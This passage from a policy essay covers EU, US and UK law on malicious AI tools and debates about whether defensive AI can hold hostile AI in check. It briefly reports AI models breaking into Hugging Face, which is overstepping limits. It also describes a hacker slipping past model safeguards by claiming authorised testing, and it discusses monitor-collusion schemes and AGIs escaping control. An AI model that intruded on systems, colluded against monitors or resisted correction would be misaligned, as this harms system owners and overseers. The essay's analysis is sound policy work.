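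The Commission deliberately set a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers take on a provider's duties only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. That is sensible for a hospital that adapts a model to its own records. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor indicator of potential harm, because a short training run can undo the model's safety training while leaving its abilities almost unchanged.

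The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a small modification had greatly changed a model's systemic risk. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts. For most models, winning the argument would only require the criminal to provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, all limited to the modification, and someone already committing fraud is unlikely to worry about these duties.

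The American state laws set their thresholds higher still. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework. The law also requires incident reports within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to much the same companies. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers,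 beginning in 2028.

These laws can still make a hostile developer's work harder by improving security at the companies it might steal or rent from. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, and that its most demanding misuse duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk. Those providers must protect their weights from theft, and the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also calls for them to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that people who misuse AI try to avoid detection, so even a careful review before release may not show how someone will later use a model to do harm.

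Enforcement so far has also depended on companies' cooperation. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about compliance. Regulators cannot hold such discussions with an anonymous seller on a criminal forum. Whether the original model's publisher should be liable for what the seller does with it is a separate question.

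### The EU ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban has no computing threshold. The official text on EUR-Lex prohibits anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

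A supplier breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable safeguards.

A hostile developer who sells a nudification app falls under the first rule, however long the app took to build. The second rule covers careless companies that never intended the harm, which is useful because a seller can always deny intent.

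The ban applies to supply and use, so someone who builds such a system and only stores it does not break the law's ban. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban on use applies to deployers, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* defines "deployer" to exclude anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A man who runs a neighbour's photograph through somebody else's app at home may therefore be outside the ban, although he may still be committing a crime under national law. If he built the app himself, a prosecutor could argue that he had put it into service, because that term includes supply for one's own use.

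Early enforcement was weak. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, who were pressing for stronger enforcement. It found that the sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

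A first-day count cannot show how well the ban will work after a year. But the only site that appeared to be gone was governed by Estonian law, which suggests that a ban works fastest on people within easy reach of a European court. The Commission has also sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of these tools. Those companies control app stores and advertising, and the Commission can fine them even when it cannot find the person behind an app.

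Another objection, raised by The Next Web in its account of an investigation by the research group AI Forensics, is that bans of this kind target named apps while the underlying models remain on Hugging Face. AI Forensics found that only 3 per cent of the small web applications it audited there moderated their own output. The objection is right about stored models, but the EU text covers more than it implies. An application that anyone can open in a browser is a working AI system, and one that readily produces such images without safeguards could break the second rule even if nobody advertised it for that purpose.

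### The UK offence of making an abuse-image generator

The United Kingdom has gone further by outlawing the AI tools themselves when they are made to generate child abuse images. It was already a crime to create or possess such images, including AI-generated ones. But the fine-tuned models used to create them were legal, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders were training ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models made to imitate 128 named victims.

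Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A person commits it by doing either of the following:

- making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images
- possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that somebody made or adapted for that use.

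The word "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights are information in electronic form, so the offence covers them even without accompanying software. It should also cover a website that rents out a generator, and a small file that changes what an existing model produces, since such a file at least "facilitates" the creation of the images.

The offence depends on what the tool was built or adapted to do. Stable Diffusion can produce abuse images once someone has altered it, but its makers did not build it for that use, so the ordinary model is outside the offence. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models offenders misuse. A person who trains the model on abuse images has adapted it for that use, however little computing the training took. A prosecutor could try to prove the purpose from the training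 images, the file name, an advertisement or the maker's messages to customers.

The wording came from a government amendment in March 2026, which the minister, Lord Hanson, described as one of several minor drafting changes (Hansard, 2026). It covers a maker only if they made or adapted the thing for the prohibited use, but it covers a holder if somebody else did, whatever the holder plans to do with it. Police who find a generator on a suspect's computer would therefore not need to find any images made with it.

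Such a broad possession offence needs defences, which the defendant has to prove. People charged with possession have a defence if they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People charged with possessing or supplying one have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. There are also defences for work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and for the intelligence services and the media regulator Ofcom.

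Safety research gets less protection. The most direct way for a company to test whether someone could turn its image model into a generator of abuse images is to try to do it. The Act separately allows the Secretary of State to permit chosen organisations to possess generators for such testing. An independent researcher without permission would have to rely on the defence for preventing crime, which is a considerable risk because the offence can carry a prison sentence.

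A hosting platform that stores a user's upload does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. The platform therefore has a strong reason to act on reports, but the section does not require it to search for generators, so a platform that rarely looks may lawfully host many of them.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, and directors who consent to a company's offence are also guilty. Under section 77, people who run an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse face up to ten years. Ministers had not brought section 72 into force by late August 2026, when the official text still marked it as "prospective".

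The same Act creates an offence for nudification tools, but with a different test. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the offence applies when "a reasonable person would consider" that someone made or supplied the tool for generating nudified images. A seller who calls a nudification app an art project could still be guilty. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply such a tool, but not possessing one.

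### Older offences of making or holding tools

Criminal law dealt with harmful software long before language models. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires members to criminalise producing or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if the person intends it to be used to commit them. The negotiators chose "primarily" as a compromise between covering only programs with no lawful use, which would have made prosecution almost impossible, and covering every program that can help an intruder, which would have included ordinary security tools. The article also expressly protects authorised testing.

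The United Kingdom's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, criminalises making, adapting or supplying an article intending it to be used for hacking, or supplying one believing that it is likely to be used that way. The Fraud Act 2006 has similar offences for fraud. Neither law mentions AI, but both define an article to include programs and data held in electronic form, so they should cover a model that a criminal has altered for hacking or scams.

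| UK law | What makes the tool criminal | Is possession enough? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | Someone made or adapted it to create child abuse images | Yes, unless the holder proves a defence | 5 years |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | The maker intends it for hacking, or the supplier believes hacking is likely | No, but obtaining it in order to hack is a crime | 2 years |
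| Fraud Act 2006, sections 6 and 7 | The maker or supplier intends it for fraud, or knows someone designed it for fraud | Only if the holder means it for use in fraud | 5 years for possession, 10 for making or supplying |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | It is a record of information likely to help a terrorist | Yes, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse | 15 years |

The criminal with the 30-billion-weight model could therefore already go to prison in Britain for making it, even though the model is thousands of times below the EU's thresholds. A prosecutor would need evidence of the model's purpose, but would not have to wait for a victim. The maker of WormGPT, who advertised a chatbot for scams, would have been easier to prosecute under these laws than someone who altered a model and told nobody.

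### Could section 72 be a model for cyber or biological tools?

Section 72 can readily punish possession because almost nobody has a good reason to hold a tool for generating child abuse images. The few who do are mostly investigators and testers, and Parliament could cover them in a page of defences.

Many people and organisations have good reasons to hold a model that attacks computers, including security firms and companies investigating a break-in, as Hugging Face was in July. An offence that copied section 72 would make all of them prove their innocence. It would also discourage small organisations from using the kind of tool that attackers will use anyway.

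Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) concludes that nobody can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate work without knowing the user's intent. It describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He presented the work as an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

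Unlike a filter, which has only the request and a claim of permission to go on, a court can ask the supposed client whether it gave permission. Investigators can also examine payments, stolen files and messages. Section 3A's focus on intent is therefore a better starting point for cyber tools than section 72's possession offence, although proving intent takes work and usually happens after the attack.

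Parliament could still borrow part of the newer law. The "reasonable person" test would help against people who sell an attack model to anyone, with a notice saying it is for educational use only. The test would work best for narrow categories such as ransomware, which has few honest uses outside research. But it would work badly for a model described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", because criminals and professional testers would both use that description. A two-year maximum sentence also looks low for someone who equips hundreds of attackers, and lawmakers could raise it without changing the law on possession.

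Biology is harder because a model that predicts how a virus might escape the immune system could help someone design a weapon, but vaccine developers need the same prediction. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to develop or hold a biological agent without a peaceful justification, but a model is not a biological agent. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act may come closer, because it covers electronic records of information useful to terrorists and allows a defence of reasonable excuse. But it was written for documents such as bomb-making manuals, and a court would have to decide whether a model, which is a file of billions of numbers, is a record of the information it can produce.

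A purpose test could work for the rare model plainly trained to help with weapons. For general biological models, requiring laboratories to have a licence to hold the most dangerous ones seems fairer than making possession a crime, because honest laboratories would know in advance whether they were within the law. However, licensing would not expose a group that never applied.

The United States would find it harder to enact a law like section 72. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin, in *United States v. Anderegg*, dismissed one possession charge against a man accused of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the First Amendment protected private possession of such images at home when they showed no real child. Other charges remained, and the government appealed. A ban on possessing a generator for such images would probably face a similar challenge.

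### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Prosecutors have brought few cases over tools made with AI, but existing laws can lead to convictions. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man of creating malware with the help of ordinary commercial chatbots, under a law that makes creating a computer virus a crime in itself. He received a suspended three-year sentence, although the authorities had found no damage from the program. The same offence would also apply to malware written by a model that a criminal had altered.

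Companies can act faster than prosecutors by suing in civil court, as Microsoft did over stolen access to its AI service. Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139 and divides its members into people who created its tools, people who supplied them and people who used them for purposes including making fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft first sued unnamed defendants, and a court order let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

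If the members had run Stable Diffusion at home, Microsoft would have had no logs and no legal claim. A civil judgment also cannot send anyone to prison, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce in Iran. The group still lost its website, and the seizure did not require arresting anyone abroad first.

Public authorities can use civil law too. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites under existing laws on unfair competition and intimate images. By mid-2025, ten of the sites were offline or blocked in California. This is a better result than the EU ban achieved on its first day, but it took most of a year, and sites can return under new names.

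Police have long seen criminal services return after being disrupted. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the networks that spread malware. In June 2026 it took down 106 servers and domains used by one such network, and Dutch police cleaned nearly 15,000 infected websites. But after the operation's earlier disruptions, SystemBC was back within three months, Bumblebee within about five and DanaBot within six.

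Uren compares takedowns to mowing a lawn, but does not think the effort is wasted. Criminals have to spend time and money rebuilding, and they become more suspicious of one another and more careful about whom they sell to. The same could happen to people who sell malicious AI. Taking down a service that rents access does more good than taking down a seller of downloads, because police can seize the service's servers and customer list but cannot recover weights that customers have already copied.

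These laws are hard to enforce across borders without help from other governments. The Addis Ababa hacker was easy to identify because he had edited his CV on a computer he had hacked and was using for attacks. Even so, police in a victim's country would have needed Ethiopia's help to arrest him. A hostile developer protected by its own government is even harder to reach, and binding that government would take a treaty.

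### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can also control the companies that supply the strongest models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after the company published their safety documentation. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

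The American order had taken a monitored model away from paying customers. Within days, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which the order did not cover, making an unmonitored model free to everyone.

Two weeks after the withdrawal, Uren argued that such controls are futile because ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. He thought the Addis Ababa hacker could have automated his attacks just as well with a model running on his own machine. He concluded that governments should worry less about export bans and guardrails and more about fixing weak systems. The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance had just made a similar call to prepare.

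The case for control is that restricting the leading companies still kept the strongest abilities from attackers who needed them for a few months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was no substitute for the withdrawn models in June, since even the later GLM-5.3 lagged well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting known flaws.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different attackers. Restricting Anthropic does not stop criminals who are satisfied with the AI abilities available last winter, and on the evidence so far, most are. It can delay a group that wants to attack a well-defended target. The delay is most useful if companies use it to find and repair flaws, as the defenders in Project Glasswing were doing with Mythos Preview.

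By that standard, withdrawing the models completely was a poor way to gain time, because honest customers lost them too. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and Anthropic would have monitored attackers who rented the models anyway. Giving the models to verified defenders first would have kept most attackers from using them while letting the repairs continue.

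## Could other AI systems hold malicious ones in check?

Defenders can use AI too. For example, a model can search a company's software for flaws so that engineers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Some researchers go further and expect that well-intentioned people will control most of the world's capable AI systems, and that those systems will block or destroy the malicious ones. If they are right, governments do not need to find every hostile developer, and a free model like GLM-5.3 is less dangerous than it looks.

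### Good AI against bad AI

The best-known supporter of this view is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces an early, half-joking version of his argument from Facebook. LeCun wrote that if someone built a malevolent general-purpose AI, other people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the narrow AI should win, because it could use all of that power to fight, while its opponent would also be trying to take over the world.

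Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, an advanced AI research institute, ignored the joke and replied that he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent AI. People in his field worried instead about systems that would do harm as a side effect of pursuing other goals. His reply somewhat supports Pistono and Yampolskiy's complaint that researchers were neglecting malevolent AI.

In January 2024, TIME asked LeCun what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate gave an AI that goal. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he answered. He predicted that smarter, good systems would take the bad one down, much as police and armies do. He wanted developers to publish their models widely so that progress would be fast and the "bad guys" would always be behind. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if models were open. LeCun replied that many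 Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly.

That is partly right, since armed criminals have not made the police useless. But police mostly arrest people after a crime and rely on the threat of arrest to deter others. The threat of prison does not deter a program, and its builder may live in a country that will not extradite them.

LeCun also thinks there is less to defend against than others believe. In 2024 he cited a RAND study which found that the models of the time did not make it easier to plan a biological attack. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he still called the dangers "very widely overstated". He compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also argued that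 language models are limited, since they can invent new things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. But hacking falls under that exception, because an exploit is code and an attacker can check it by running it.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the argument from resources more exact in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines a hostile AI that controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, while people with good intentions control the other 99 per cent. He divides those people into 99 groups, each with its own AI and as many resources as the hostile system. If the hostile system finds a good way to turn its share into more influence, every group can copy the method. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each should expect to end up with a hundredth of the total, and the 99 groups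 together keep about 99 per cent.

The name comes from a proof in game theory that, in some games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it instead.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. For example, the groups' own AI systems might not do what the groups want, or might be weaker because their makers gave up some ability for safety. He used the assumption mainly to identify which problems researchers would have to solve to make it roughly true.

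The assumption that players compete for shares of a fixed total is the weak point when a developer is hostile. A man who wants to buy up a town will lose to neighbours with 99 times as much money. But if he wants to burn it down, he needs only matches, and the neighbours cannot get their houses back by copying him. The assumption therefore works fairly well for a criminal group that wants a larger share of something, such as influence over a market, but badly for anyone who wants to cause destruction.

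LeCun's narrow defender has a similar problem, because the attacker can be the more specialized side. A malicious AI built only to shut down hospitals isn't also trying to take over the world, whereas a hospital's staff and computers have to defend against it while caring for patients.

### Defence as something to build

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that even a perfect method for making AI behave would not make the world safe, because someone "incompetent, irresponsible, or malicious" could still "build something nasty". He concludes that safety needs a stable defence, which he thinks will require very capable AI.

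People would need a way to trust the defenders, so Drexler proposes dividing the abilities among several AI systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and people would choose among them with advice from other systems that look for faults. Specialised agents would carry out small steps, and separate systems would monitor the work and report to people. To get a harmful plan approved, a defender would need the cooperation of the systems that check its plans.

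Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion hard: many systems with different training and conflicting goals, limits on what they can tell one another, and a setup in which a single honest critic can expose the plot. To see why the differences matter, suppose five critics each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a deception. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. If they are copies of one model and fail on the same cases, the chance is still one in five.

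The scheme is a good reply to people who fear a single all-powerful guardian, but it has drawbacks. Every review takes time, and a hostile developer can leave reviews out. Drexler also wants some systems to search for destructive strategies in simulations so that others can find ways to prevent them, but the results would be an attractive target for theft.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, an approach he calls "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he took seriously both the fear that AI kills everyone and the fear that people respond by giving all power to one protective body, which becomes a "Big Brother" that nobody can escape. Better locks, filters and vaccines reduce the first danger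 without putting anyone in charge of the world, which is why they appeal to people who agree about little else in AI policy.

### What attackers have that defenders lack

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that good AI systems would be enough to defend against dangerous ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Byrnes writes about an AGI that has escaped human control, but his objections apply equally to one that a hostile developer releases on purpose.

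He argues that attack is often easier than defence, that people may not trust a powerful defender enough to let it act, and that defenders have limited resources. Resources can be limited even when the good side owns nearly everything, because it spends most of what it owns on other things. If the good side has $99 billion and attackers have $1 billion, putting 1 per cent into defence provides $990 million, slightly less than the attackers' budget. Spread evenly over 1,000 possible targets, that is less than $1 million each, while the attackers can concentrate on one.

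Byrnes also thinks that defenders may have to prevent some dangerous systems from being built, because once one is running it is too late. Defenders would then need to find hostile developers, and even a defender clever enough to defeat any opponent wouldn't know where to look for them.

Byrnes sees little hope in ordinary measures such as better computer security or international coordination. He thinks the drastic options that remain are also unlikely to happen: stopping everyone from building AGI by force, letting friendly systems defend the world in ways that people could not correct, or building an enormous defence after a first catastrophe. A friendly system that people could not correct would also closely resemble the machine in the off-switch game that is certain of its goal. It would protect people only if its builders had got that goal exactly right.

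In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers the claim that good AI will win because there are more good people than bad. He does not accept that good owners guarantee good systems, or that a majority of good systems must beat a minority of bad ones. An attacker can choose the kind of attack that defenders handle worst. His example is a biological weapon, which someone could develop in secret and release all at once, before defenders had begun looking for a cure.

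Armies have seldom used such weapons, he says, largely because a disease may infect their own side. That risk would not deter an AI that meant to kill everyone. It would deter most human attackers, but it might not deter a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, so it is least effective against the most dangerous people.

LeCun and his supporters can reply that defenders also have advantages. Defenders own the systems being targeted, can examine them from the inside and can repair them before anyone attacks. Bengio himself thinks people should try to build countermeasures. How much those advantages help depends on how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both sides get better AI.

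### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more in the same contest. Many discussions instead treat that balance as fixed for a given technology. In simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, they found that growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they called "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

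An invented example shows how it works. A piece of software has 100 flaws that somebody could find. Attackers find a share a of them. Defenders find and fix a share d, and the two sides search independently. A flaw is exposed if attackers have found it and defenders have not fixed it, so:

exposed flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d)

When both sides find the same share of flaws, the number exposed rises until each side finds half, and then falls. With very weak tools that find only 10 per cent, 9 flaws are exposed, because attackers know about so few. When each side finds half, 25 are exposed. If better AI lets both sides find 90 per cent, the number falls to 9, although attackers now know about many more flaws than before.

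All this assumes that users install every fix. If only a share i of the fixes reaches the machines that need them, the formula becomes 100 × a × (1 − d × i).

| Share of fixes installed | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% | Each side finds all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

When only half the fixes are installed, finding 90 per cent of the flaws leaves 49.5 exposed, nearly twice as many as the 25 in the middle of the top row. The number of exposed flaws never falls as the tools improve. In this model, defenders gain from better AI on both sides only if users install more than half the fixes and the tools have passed a certain level. A defensive AI that is very good at finding flaws can therefore make little difference to an old hospital scanner that nobody updates.

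The true figure may be worse, because attackers can learn where a flaw was from its published fix. In the 90 per cent case with half the fixes installed, defenders have published fixes for 90 flaws but installed only 45. If attackers use the published fixes to work out the other 45 flaws, and also find 9 of the 10 that defenders missed, 54 flaws are exposed.

It also matters which side gets a better tool first. If both sides initially find half the flaws and all fixes are installed, 25 flaws are exposed. If defenders get the tool first and finish their repairs, d rises to 0.9 while a stays at 0.5, and the number of exposed flaws falls to 5, then rises to 9 when attackers catch up. If attackers get it first, the number rises to 45 before defenders bring it down to 9. Both sequences end at the same number, but attackers can do more damage along the way when they go first. This is the main argument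 for giving defenders a head start, and against LeCun's preference for giving everyone a strong model on the same day.

The two sides probably don't search independently either. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds half. If both find the same 50, defenders fix every flaw that attackers know about. If they find opposite halves, 50 flaws are exposed. Defenders therefore have a reason to search their software with the models that attackers are most likely to use, including the free ones.

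Reducing the number of exposed flaws does not guarantee safety, because an attacker may need only one. If each exposed flaw independently gave an attacker a 20 per cent chance of breaking in, 25 flaws would make a break-in almost certain, and 9 would leave the chance at 87 per cent. With both sides at 99 per cent and every fix installed, only about one flaw would remain exposed, and the chance would be about 20 per cent. Defenders therefore get most of the benefit near the end of the process, if they reach it. New software brings new flaws, so they may have to keep searching to stay there.

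### Biology and persuasion

Software fixes have an advantage that hardly any other kind of defence shares. Once engineers have written and tested a fix, they can copy the file to a million machines at almost no cost.

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Regulators did not authorise it until December, because the company had to test and manufacture it. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved very little of that time, and the disease would have kept spreading. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every three days, about 100,000 will have it after a month and, if nothing slows it, about 100 million after two.

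In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known scenario about superhuman AI, Buterin suggests ways to shorten the delay, such as automatically turning the discovery of a new disease into instructions for adjusting people's immune systems, and building factories that could make what is needed locally. He also imagines tiny air filters inside the nose, mouth and lungs, though he calls this part of the list science fiction.

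Ordinary air filters in buildings are a more practical version of the same idea. They work against diseases that nobody has identified, so defenders can install them before an attack. But someone has to pay for them in every school and office. In biology, a counterweight does the most good if people use it years in advance, and even then an attacker needs only one disease that gets past those defenses.

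A defensive AI can't patch a person's beliefs the way it can patch software. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) imagines large numbers of AI "trolls" that study the people they want to influence and then talk to each one individually. He later cited a study from EPFL, a Swiss university, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had personal information about the person it was talking to. A defensive AI could warn the target, but the target would have to trust the warning more than a friendly troll that had been agreeing with him for weeks.

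Platforms can copy some defences against persuasion, such as filters for false accounts. Delaying large payments is more like a software fix, because a bank can do it whatever the customer believes. Political lies are harder to defend against, because there is no payment to delay, and a government that installed an AI to correct its citizens' opinions would rightly alarm many of them.

| Kind of attack | Can defenders copy a fix? | What slows the defence |
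|---|---|---|
| On software | Yes, almost free | Testing, old machines, owners who don't install fixes |
| With a disease | The design, but not the doses | Trials, factories, delivery, people who refuse |
| By persuasion | Filters and payment rules, but not judgement | Distrust, free speech, a different message for each target |

### Striking back

LeCun's good systems would take down the bad ones, which often means entering somebody else's computer. This is usually a crime. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both forbid unauthorised access to computers, and neither has an exception for victims who are defending themselves. A company whose defensive AI traces an attack to a server in another country may record the evidence and block the connection, but it may not break in and delete the attacker's model.

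In 2017 and again in 2019, members of the US House of Representatives proposed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given legal protection to some victims who entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. Congress did not pass it. The restriction on entering other people's computers puts defenders at a disadvantage, because a lawful system needs permission to use a machine, while a malicious one can spread to any machine it can break into and pay for its work with stolen money.

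Still, there are good reasons for the rule. Attackers commonly work through hacked computers, so the server that appears to be attacking may belong to a clinic. A defensive AI that was right 99 times in 100 would hit about 100 innocent owners in 10,000 strikes, and two defensive systems could mistake each other for attackers. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia broke into computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its heavy traffic disrupted networks that Blaster had not.

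Governments have more freedom to act. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission but without first asking the owners, deleted back doors that attackers had left on hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software. But it acted about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks, and it did not repair the underlying flaws. In May 2025 Japan passed a law that lets its police and armed forces disable computers used in serious attacks, normally with an independent body's prior approval.

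Courts could approve certain actions in advance so that a defensive AI could take them within minutes. Cloud companies could also reserve the right in their contracts to shut down a customer's machine when there is strong evidence of an attack, which would make the shutdown lawful without any new power to hack. Neither approach would work on a private server in a country that won't cooperate. Only another state might act there, and sabotage between states is risky.

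Even a perfect strike achieves less than LeCun's phrase suggests, because it destroys only a running copy of the malicious system. The hostile developer can keep the weights on an offline drive and start again the next day. Striking back is most useful for stopping an attack under way, while repairing the flaw that let the attacker in protects against every copy.

### Who controls the defenders?

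A system that could find and destroy any malicious AI in the world would need to watch very many computers, enter them at will and act before people could review its decisions. Anyone who stole it, or took over the organisation that ran it, could use it as a malicious AI more powerful than any it was built to destroy. The system's own goals might also be wrong. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face although OpenAI intended no harm, and a defender with much greater powers could make a more harmful mistake.

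Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* is the most detailed attempt to answer this question. It proposes that a network of laboratories in several democracies develop defensive AI as a "Plan B" for when regulation fails. The laboratories would be independent non-profits, funded mainly by governments and devoted only to defending humanity against rogue AI. A multinational body would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. The rules would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance.

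He wants several laboratories because any one of them might build a rogue AI by accident, much as a democracy can elect a government that then dismantles it. If the laboratories share their progress, a rogue system from one of them would face several good ones of at least equal ability. He also wants them to keep their methods secret from everyone else, since an attacker who read about a defence could design around it.

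Secrecy conflicts with his hope for democratic control, because voters can't judge what they are not allowed to see and would have to rely on inspectors with access. Sharing work between laboratories also increases the risk from leaks. If each of ten laboratories had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent, and one leak could expose what all ten had discovered. A single laboratory would leak less often, but nobody could stop it if it turned malicious.

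Membership is another difficulty, because a network of democracies would exclude China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Bengio proposes to link the network to a global body and share some safety methods with every country. That could spread defences widely, but it would give Beijing little say over how the network used its strongest systems. Bengio also concedes that governments may fund such work to gain an advantage over one another, and says they would have to negotiate the rules to prevent this.

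It is hard to say how large the defenders' lead should be. Buterin pointed out to 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same. If the growth rate itself rises as systems improve, a small lead becomes a large one. In an invented example, two systems start with power levels of 20 and 10, and every year each one gains the square of its level divided by 100. After two years they are at about 29.8 and 12.2, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 2.4, and it keeps rising. A growing lead is reassuring if the defenders hold it, for as long as they behave well. But the same growth could let one laboratory in Bengio's network dominate the others, and the network depends on none of them getting far ahead.

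Bengio doubts that a single dominant guardian would provide safety, though some people would accept one for that reason. He argues that a government with that much power would probably concentrate on keeping it, as authoritarian governments have done before. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. A dominant defender would reduce the risk of chaos by increasing the concentration of power.

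Most useful counterweights need much less power than this. A model that repairs its owner's software needs access only to that software. One that monitors a company's network for intruders needs access to much more, but its owner can still turn it off. The danger grows mainly when a defender acts on other people's systems, where the law is also strictest.

### When a counterweight works

A counterweight has a good chance of preventing harm under these conditions:

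- Defenders can see the attack coming, or have a defence that works without knowing what the attack will be.
- The defence reaches the likely targets before the attack does.
- Society can survive the attacks that get through.
- The defender has lawful authority over the systems it acts on.
- People can correct or replace the defender, and no one defender is stronger than all the rest.

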